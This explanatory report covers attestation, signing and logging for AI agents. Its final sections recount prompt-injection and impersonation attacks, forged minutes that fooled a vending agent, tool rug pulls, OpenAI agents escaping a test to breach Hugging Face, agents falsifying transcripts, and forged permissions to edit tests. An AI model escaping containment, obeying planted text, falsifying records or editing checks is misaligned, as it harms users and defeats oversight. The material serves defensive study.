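An agent has more parts than an ordinary program, and some of them change with every request:

| Part | Is there an approved value to compare it with? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, until the operator updates the model |
| Agent program and policy code | Yes, for each release |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Yes, if the operator doesn't vary it by customer or date |
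| Tool list | Yes for names and local code, but a tool on another company's server can change unnoticed |
| Conversation, web pages, emails, memory | No |

The processor can hash an email as easily as a program, and the hash can later show which email the assistant read. But nobody can list the hashes of all acceptable emails in advance.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares several of the stable parts (the model, the tools' code and a hash of the system prompt) with values recorded at setup immediately before each run, and blocks the agent if any of them differ. So far this is a simulation. The checks run in the same process as the system they protect and don't measure the host computer, so someone who controlled the host could falsify the results. They also cover only the first agent that handles a request, not later ones.

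### Releasing a key only to the approved build

Suppose the travel app's company rents machines from a cloud provider and wants its signing key to reach only the approved assistant. It keeps the key in a separate key service. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let a small number stand for each part's hash: 31 for the program, 58 for the model, 12 for the system prompt and 44 for the tools. The machine combines them by multiplying the running value by 10, adding the next number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder:

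```
program:         0 × 10 + 31 =  31  →  31
model:          31 × 10 + 58 = 368  →  77
system prompt:  77 × 10 + 12 = 782  →   6
tools:           6 × 10 + 44 = 104  →   7
```

The approved measurement is 7. If someone adds an instruction to send refunds to a different card, the prompt's number might become 13, and the final value would be 17. (With this toy formula, an attacker could adjust the tools to get back to 7. Real hash functions make that infeasible.)

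When the assistant starts, it creates a temporary key pair inside the enclave. The key service sends the random number 5821. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, that number and a fingerprint of the temporary public key. If everything matches, the service encrypts the signing key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.

| Who asks for the key | Measurement | Random number | Result |
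|---|---|---|---|
| Approved assistant | 7 | 5821 | Key released |
| Assistant with the altered prompt | 17 | 5821 | Refusal |
| Impostor with yesterday's report | 7 | 3306 | Refusal |

The assistant with the altered prompt can keep its name. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) similarly describes a modified service that still uses its original name but cannot reproduce the approved measurements.

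This arrangement protects the travel app's company from its cloud provider, but it does much less for the airline, which still sees an ordinary signature. The company decides which measurements to approve, and it could approve a dishonest build. To be sure what software is running, the airline would have to check the reports itself or rely on an auditor, and it would need to know what software the number 7 stands for. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows issuers to consider enclave evidence before they give an agent credentials, but does not require it.

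### Attested agents in tests

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and their model on an NVIDIA H100. Its reports cover the platform, the model, the agent's code and policy, the user's input and the output. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse these measurements, so a later request adds only its own input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

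On a benchmark of realistic web tasks, Omega took on average 7% longer per turn than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, a lighter way to keep programs apart. These figures exclude the time spent on measurement and come from a prototype that lacks the design's hardware barriers between agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add almost no delay.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest something narrower. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules, and users normally have only the operator's word that it is running. Operators also want to keep their agents' prompts secret. The enclave therefore measures a public program that contains the guardrail, and loads the private agent afterwards. For each message x and response r, the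 signed report contains the program's measurement m and a second fingerprint:

```
d = Hash(x, r)
```

A user can compute the expected m from the public code, and use d to confirm that the report belongs to this conversation.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer. Producing a report added 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though still only $0.19 an hour. The checks caught all 10 simulated attempts to modify the guardrail, all 100 to modify the report and all 100 to modify the response.

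The guardrail, Llama Guard 3, did worse. It screens text for harmful content but caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. It also ran on an outside service, as did the agent's model, GPT-5.1, so the attestation report could show at most that the program contacted the right service, not which model answered. Many commercial agents also rent their models, so a full check would need attestation from the model's host as well. Otsuka and colleagues describe a complementary method, SVIP, which aims to show that a specific model produced a specific output.

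### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three physical attacks on enclaves. In each, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel's SGX |
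| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel's SGX and TDX; secrecy on AMD's SEV-SNP |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed the other two. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a common weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize values without decrypting them.

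The most serious attacks for agents are those that steal attestation keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, even software running outside an enclave. In the travel app example, he would sign a report containing measurement 7, random number 5821 and his own public key, and the key service would send him the signing key. The researchers also ran a model without any protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

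The makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged its earlier statement that such attacks are "out of scope", and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a processor update cannot fix the memory encryption.

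This position is reasonable for a guarded data center. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many services use enclaves so that users don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. They describe two remedies, which are verifying that a machine is in a secure location and accepting only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse machines. These measures all reduce the danger, but users again have to trust whoever guards the building.

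Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 software-only attack that could let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes released or planned for the flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software attack, which extracted the secret at the root of attestation from AMD's older EPYC Milan processor.

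### Relaying a genuine machine's report

An impostor may not need a stolen key if it can pass off a genuine machine's answer as its own, as in the Angolan story. TU Dresden researcher Sardar (2026) describes this relay attack with a genuine AI agent in the bomber's place. The agent answers the verifier's random number with a signed report.

Designers try to prevent this by tying the report to the encrypted connection that carries it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Sardar tested seven ways to do this, and none prevented relaying. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

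*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a related attack that diverts a connection to a different server. The attestation report identifies the software but not necessarily the machine, so a user trying to reach a computer in a guarded data center may be connected to one in an attacker's garage. This makes the physical attacks more dangerous, because one compromised machine can stand in for many secure ones.

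*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from the confidential computing company Anjuna, objects that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, and better designs are possible. Sardar proposes attesting after the connection is set up, a design still under formal analysis. The travel app's key service has a simpler defense, since it encrypts the signing key with the public key in the report. An impostor who relays a genuine report cannot decrypt the signing key as long as the temporary private key stays inside the enclave.

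### Verified code and unverified behavior

Even if the hardware is sound and nobody relays the report, a measurement only identifies software. If the approved model contains a hidden backdoor, its hash will still match the approved value. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves properly once Omega has validated it. An auditor can check this assumption for a short program by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so trust in an approved model depends on how well it was tested.

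Malicious instructions can also mislead a sound model. Bodea and colleagues planted such instructions in an agent's context, for example that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and then asked it to buy one guitar. Across five types of attack, the agent took the malicious action about 98% of the time. Attestation alone would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the agent was running the intended model throughout.

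None of the attacks succeeded when ordinary code outside the model enforced a policy, such as a limit of one purchase, though stopping one type depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, which makes this result less impressive. Even with the policies, the agent was less useful under attack than under normal conditions. It made the correct tool call 99% of the time under normal conditions, 71% with planted instructions, and 81% when the policies were added.

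These results suggest that an airline would gain more from knowing that a short, readable program prevents the assistant from sending refunds to a new card than from knowing the hash of a model whose behavior it cannot predict. The program's policy has to be right, because attestation will confirm a faulty one just as reliably, and the agent must not be able to get around it. Jin and colleagues warn that the private agent, which their enclave loads without measuring, might run commands that bypass the guardrail, and they suggest restricting it to prompts that cannot execute. A dishonest operator can also study a public guardrail until he finds text that it lets through. For these reasons, they say that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

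*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation to actions. AEGIS, its system for agents on supercomputers, checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job, and looks for suspicious patterns across several agents. This could catch an agent that starts copying files unrelated to its job. It would not help if the job allows the harmful action, such as a cancellation prompted by a stranger's email.

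### Chip makers and customers' own devices

For every agent, the chain of certificates ends at a company such as Intel, AMD or Amazon. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of the evidence depends on the enclave's design, up-to-date reference values and trust in the hardware vendor. An airline can hardly inspect a processor itself, even though it can choose its own auditor. SC Media reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can give Europe real independence in the cloud. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other. This helps agents on different clouds work together, but the airline then depends on both chipmakers.

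The problem is harder when the assistant runs on the customer's own laptop, as Perplexity's Comet browser does. Attestation could in principle distinguish genuine copies of Comet from modified ones, but the laptop's owner has physical access to it, a situation chipmakers exclude for their servers. An older version of SGX for consumer machines did resist this type of memory attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A signing program would fit in 512 megabytes, but a language model would not, since even a small one with eight billion weights needs about eight gigabytes at one byte per weight.

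*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead attests programs on a user's machine with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records what the machine loads. The request for evidence and the evidence itself must pass through the application being checked, so a malicious application could forward the request to another computer that runs the approved software. To prevent this, the protocol has to tie the evidence to the intended machine.

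If websites required hardware attestation, they could also refuse any browser or operating system they had not approved. This would give stores a much more effective way to exclude rival shopping assistants than the barrier Amazon put up against Comet. When an assistant runs on a customer's own device, an airline might do better to accept it without attestation but limit what it can do, for example by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the ticket.

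## Signed records: showing where an agent's tools and outputs came from

An assistant running approved software may still rely on a seat-map tool hosted by another company, and it may produce a document that people read long after it has stopped running. Attesting the assistant's own machine covers neither of these. The tool's provider and the document's publisher can instead sign what they release. Someone who relies on a signed item may take the signature to mean that:

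- this party produced it;
- nobody has changed it since;
- it is true, or somebody permitted it.

If the signer has kept the key secure, a valid signature shows who signed a record and that the record has not changed since. It does not show that the record is true, because a company can sign a false statement.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent learns about a tool from the tool's definition, which gives its name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server that hosts the tool supplies this definition, and the basic protocol gives the agent no way to verify it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. In tool poisoning, an attacker copies the name, description and supposed maker of a trusted tool so that the user or the model picks the copy. In a rug pull, a provider gets approval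 for a harmless tool and changes it later. In the paper's hypothetical example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but, weeks after approval, starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, reports that MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that the registry of MCP servers tracks their descriptions, software packages and web addresses, but not their tools' definitions.

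ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would add a check to the agent's software:

1. The provider signs the whole definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs.
2. The agent's software checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model.
3. The user approves the tool, and the software saves the version number and a fingerprint of the definition.
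4. When the software receives the definition again, it compares both with the saved values. It asks the user again if the version is newer or the fingerprint differs.

Suppose a customer has approved version 1.0 of a seat-map tool:

| What happens | Signature | Fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger alters the description | Invalid | Not compared | Rejection |
| The provider adds a permission and releases version 1.1 | Valid | Different | The customer decides again |
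| The provider adds a permission but keeps the number 1.0 | Valid | Different | The software logs tampering and the customer decides again |
| The provider changes only the program on its server | Valid | Same | No warning |
| The provider was malicious from the start | Valid | Same | No warning |

The definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's interface (the requests it accepts and the answers it returns) to catch some changes on the server. But a tool could keep the same interface and send a copy of every request to someone else. Zhou and Zhang point out that ETDI's records support decisions about permissions, which other services have to enforce. If the user's computer keeps the wallpaper tool out of the documents folder, the tool can't steal the files there, whatever the provider has signed. This protection is weaker for a document scanner, which needs the files to do its job.

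### Agent cards and model files

An agent may also hand work to another company's agent. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its web address and how to log in. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that someone who alters a card could redirect requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have.

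*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how signing prevents this. The signer first converts the card to a standard form, because two copies that list the same facts in a different order would have different fingerprints. The client converts the card it receives to the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's key. The check fails if anyone has changed the address or the skills.

However, signing is optional. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the A2A specification recommends that clients verify signatures when a card has them. An attacker could therefore replace a signed card with an unsigned one, and only clients that require a signature would reject it. In Ghumare's sample code, the signature points to a key on the agent's website. An intruder who took over that website could replace both the card and the key, and only clients that had saved the old key would detect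 the change.

Public agent cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers read them all and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". Its publisher could have signed that card correctly, so a valid signature does not show that a card is benign.

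A signature doesn't show that a card's text is trustworthy, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested language models as screeners. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also about 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also almost half of the benign cards. The reviewers had judged only the cards' text, so even a perfect score would not show how the agents behave.

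Developers can sign model files too. A large model has many files, so the developer can list a fingerprint of each one and sign the list. Anyone who downloads the model from another site can then check every file against the list. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing placed their own software in the company's internal cache under the name of a trusted program, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. A signature check can expose such a substitute, but neither it nor attestation can detect a backdoor in the original model.

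### One notice from the airline to its readers

Signatures can also cover what people and agents produce. *C2PA content credentials*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for news media, describes C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) as an industry standard for embedding signed information in an image. The information covers who created the image, how they edited it and which tools they used. The signed record also contains a fingerprint of the image, and an edited version can carry a new record that refers to the old one.

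Programmers and coding agents can sign their commits. A commit is a saved version of a project that contains fingerprints of the project's files and of the previous commit, so a signature on it also protects the earlier history from undetected changes. The author's name on an unsigned commit is as easy to fake as a web request's user-agent string.

Suppose the airline publishes a notice, as an image, that passengers affected by a strike can claim a refund until May 31. The travel app's agent turns it into a simpler poster, adds the poster to the app's website and emails it to a subscriber, who shares it:

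| Step | What the signature covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The airline publishes the notice | The exact image | The airline |
| The agent makes the poster | The poster, a list of edits and a fingerprint of the notice | The travel app's company |
| The agent adds the poster to the website | All the website's files and the previous commit | Whoever holds the commit key |
| The subscriber's mail service accepts the email | The message as it arrived | The mail service, if it issues receipts |
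| The subscriber posts the poster on social media | Nothing, if the platform removes the credential | Nobody |

A reader can detect it if a prankster changes the date on the finished poster to May 13, because the fingerprint no longer matches. But if the agent misreads the notice and writes May 13 itself, every signature in the table is still valid. The credential identifies the original notice, so a careful reader can look up the date there. However, none of the signatures shows that anyone at the company checked the poster or allowed the agent to send it. If the agent used an employee's commit key, the website's records would list her as the signer.

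### Few images carry credentials, and platforms miss many

On July 1, 2026, IPTC found C2PA credentials in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. With credentials this rare, a reader can infer as little from a missing one as from a missing signature on a web request.

Social platforms also fail to label much of the AI content they receive. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported an audit of five platforms that had promised to label such content. It posted more than 200 images and videos that it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, which covered 516 posts.

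Part of the trouble is that AI tools and platforms don't all use the same signals. IPTC reports that Meta AI marks its images in a different metadata field from the C2PA record. Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

These audits measure whether platforms label uploads but not whether they preserve the credential, so it is uncertain how often the credential is lost. Make Influence, a marketing company, says that most major social platforms remove C2PA data when they recompress an upload, even if they have used the data to add their own label. Someone who saves the picture then has no signature to check and must trust the platform's label.

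People who do see provenance information may infer more from it than it proves. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed each participant six news previews, with or without provenance labels. The labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a named publisher has a reputation to lose, but a staged photograph can carry the same label.

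### Receipts and logs of an agent's actions

Investigators often need to know what an agent did as well as what it produced. A log of its actions can link its entries with fingerprints, much as a repository links commits:

```
h1 = fingerprint(entry 1)
h2 = fingerprint(entry 2, h1)
h3 = fingerprint(entry 3, h2)
```

Altering entry 1 changes h1, and therefore h2 and h3. A company that keeps its own log could alter the entry and recalculate all three hashes, but the new h3 would not match a copy that an outsider had already saved.

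*Right to History* (2026) proposes recording agents' actions in an append-only log, like the public logs that track website certificates. Such a log can supply short proofs that it contains a particular entry and that today's version only adds to yesterday's. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

Even an unbroken chain cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore distinguishes integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (every action has an entry). Testing completeness requires a second record that the agent does not write. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes using a receipt from the party that receives the agent's request.

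Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Did it meet the policy? |
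|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant three seconds before sending | Yes |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | No matching grant | No, if this log is complete |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Lost for that hour | Impossible to tell |

The gateway recorded deliveries of tx-19 and tx-23 with matching attachments, so the auditor does not have to rely on the agent's own report that it sent them. Email tx-23 alone contradicts the firm's claim. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because the auditor would have to match every delivery that month with a grant. Even then, the records could not show what the person understood when giving approval.

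The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Tracing the Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events but says the company did not know which model was behind them. The company also did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability.

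The agents had used Hugging Face users' logins, which they found exposed on the internet, so the credentials identified those users. The agents had not signed anything that identified OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It also said that its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

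The matching credentials suggested that both companies might be investigating the same incident, and the server name and shared account added support. This evidence came from ordinary records that separate organizations held and then compared. It is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed account by Hugging Face. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. They recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base, and compared them with the platform's own logs.

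That comparison mattered because agents can falsify their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Signing a transcript after an agent has falsified it would only preserve the false version.

Tracing the actions to OpenAI also did not show that anyone there had permitted them. OpenAI says the actions were unintended. Checking that claim requires other evidence, such as the agents' instructions, the test's settings and the staff's response to warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity on its research network to an earlier run of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

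## Agents with valid credentials that obey the wrong person

An airline can check an assistant's signature, token and software, but the assistant still has to work out whose instructions to follow. It reads the customer's messages alongside web pages, emails and replies from other agents, which almost anyone may have written. If it follows a stranger's instruction, it presents the same valid credentials as when it follows the customer's.

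### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

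One remedy is a capability, a reference to an object that also grants the right to use that object. Under this system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user had one for the billing file. *AgentCap* (2026) applies capabilities to the actions of AI agents, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes confused-deputy failures in frameworks for building agents.

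Prompt injection makes an AI agent a confused deputy, because the model treats an attacker's planted text as an instruction. Hardy's compiler had a separate slot for the file name, but a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) therefore consider prompt injection a structural feature of these agents that no simple fix will remove.

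### One planted web page

Suppose the customer asks her assistant to cancel booking K7Q2ZX and get back as much money as it can. The assistant opens a travel forum page for advice on refunds. Among the genuine tips, a stranger has written that refunds for this fare have to go to a particular card. The assistant mistakes this for part of the procedure and asks the airline to cancel the booking and send the refund to the stranger's card.

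| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the request, including its body | The travel app's key signed exactly this request | Pass |
| Key-bound token | The customer delegated to this assistant, which holds the right key | Pass |
| Scope `bookings.cancel` | The delegation covers cancelling | Pass |
| Attestation | The approved program, model and standing instructions are running | Pass |
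| Signed action log | Nobody has altered the record of what the assistant did | Pass |
| Token's limit: refund to the original card | The customer approved this destination | Fail |

Nobody has stolen a token or forged a signature. If the airline had issued a token with only the broad scope, the stranger would have received the money, and the log would have recorded the payment accurately. The last check differs because it compares the action with a limit that the customer set and the forum page could not change.

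Telling the assistant to obey only the customer would provide only limited protection, because the model may misjudge who wrote something. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, named the wrong sender for a message whose body imitated the record of another email. Claude Code, a programming agent, attributed an attacker's chat message to an administrator. The mail or chat service could identify the account that sent each message, but the model relied on text the attacker had written.

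### Strangers and false owners

Shapira and colleagues tested how agents handle such situations over a longer period. They set up six OpenClaw agents and gave them email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Each could run any command on its own virtual computer. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

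Often the researchers didn't need to impersonate anyone. Two agents, Mira and Doug, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that he was short of time and received a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash then sent him the text of nine unrelated messages. A fourth agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail, but handed over the whole email with the number in it.

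One researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer still for ordinary code to compare the IDs before the message reaches the model, since Ash could compare them but did so in only one of the two channels.

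Another researcher gained more lasting control by persuading Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, so he later added a list of banned members and invented holidays with special rules, much as a rug pull changes a tool after it has been approved. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the link to another agent without being told to.

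*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes a similar attack on OpenClaw's record of its owner. An attacker adds a false backup address to the owner's profile. When the owner later asks the agent to back up its settings, the agent uploads credentials to the attacker. The agent still recognizes that credentials are sensitive, but the profile makes the destination look authorized.

The agents in the Discord study also resisted many attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to forge an email's sender. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it was not designed to measure how often they happen.

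### Forged board minutes in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try to mislead an agent that ran a vending machine. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers in the newsroom's chat. It started with $1,000 and had a limit of $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

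Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, reprinted by To Vima, describes two successful appeals to false authority. In the first, the paper's director of data journalism told Claudius it was breaking a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius.

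For a while, Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed it a forged PDF about the company's legal status and fake board meeting notes. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again. One message to Anthropic or to Andon Labs, the startup that had set up the machine, would have exposed the forgery.

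Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) confirms that the company extended the test to the newsroom to see how the shop would fare in a hostile setting it did not control. It also describes an earlier vote in Anthropic's own office on what to call the chief executive agent. An employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organization had backed one name, and Claudius believed it. Claudius then mistook the vote for an election and announced that a human employee, Mihir, was now the real chief executive.

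Anthropic had added no special defenses. It suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and it told the Journal that a long message history might also have made Claudius lose track of its rules. Seymour did little to prevent such mistakes, partly because it was built on the same model and shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

### False claims from other agents

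An agent may also receive a false claim of authority from another agent, which may be repeating what a third agent told it. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) examines agents that tell their supervisor that their role has grown. Some forge records of earlier assignments or mislead other agents into recommending them, so that the claim seems to have independent support.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured how often models act on false approvals. In a typical task, a model receives a message that someone has approved an expense, but the official record, which the model cannot see, contradicts the message. The model can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing. If it requests the payment, the payment tool checks the attached proof of approval before releasing any money.

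In one set of 48 tasks, the researchers attached invalid proofs:

| Model | Requested the forbidden action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the tool rejects every invalid proof. They still show that a system can safely use an easily deceived model for an action if the tool checks the proof. After 257 of these rejections, the researchers showed the model the true record, and each time it chose a safe next step.

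The tool cannot detect a false request that has been properly signed. If one manager's signature is enough, one dishonest manager or stolen key can approve a false expense. If two of three signatures are required, two signers have to be compromised. In a separate test with Llama, the tool carried out every false request that enough compromised signers had signed.

Stricter rules can also block legitimate actions. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude carried out only 0.8% of the justified actions. Llama completed all of its justified actions in the later test, but the researchers had picked it partly because it behaved suitably in a pilot, so its result is weak evidence about other models.

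Another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggests that credentials can make models more willing to act on claims without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Claude acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when they came with authenticated delegation than when they were unsigned, and it acted on true claims more often by a similar amount. *PCM* (2026) proposes checking the claims themselves. For example, when one agent asks another to refund $120, the second agent compares the first agent's claim with a record of what happened, signed by a service outside the first agent's control.

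False claims about other matters work too. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that in conversations where one agent had orders to deceive a reviewer, the reviewer approved 43% of requests that came with a false claim and 27% of those that did not.

### Information that may inform but not authorize

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey offers the principle that information can inform an agent's decision without granting the agent any authority. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner organization's contact. The agent may rely on a trusted directory that identifies the contact as Alice, because the user has already approved sending the report to whoever holds that role. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a new recipient, which only someone with the right to expand the user's permission can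 approve.

If the customer has left the timing to the assistant, the assistant could therefore use the forum page's information that cancelling before Friday is cheaper. The page could not authorize adding a new card. The Journal's forged minutes fail the same test. Claudius may learn what customers would like from a document one of them shares, but such a document can't suspend the chief executive.

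Limiting the form of the answers an agent accepts doesn't stop it from obeying the wrong person. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent that asks a source whether it may release a confidential draft and accepts only "yes" or "no". The agent could still release the draft after a "yes" from a source with no right to decide.

### Ranking instructions and separating data

The simplest defense is to have the model apply this principle itself. Developers train and instruct it to put its standing rules above the user's requests, and both above anything it reads while working. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested this ranking with a forged permission. Each task contained a real software bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The standing rules barred the agent from editing the tests, but the agent also received a lower-ranking message with a false claim that a principal had authorized such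 edits.

Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a test in 20 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited a test in one of 14 attempts and undid the change on its next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of 18, both times when it had a full set of editing tools. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably, but they suggest that recent models often resist a forged permission, and that a standing rule alone does not guarantee that they will.

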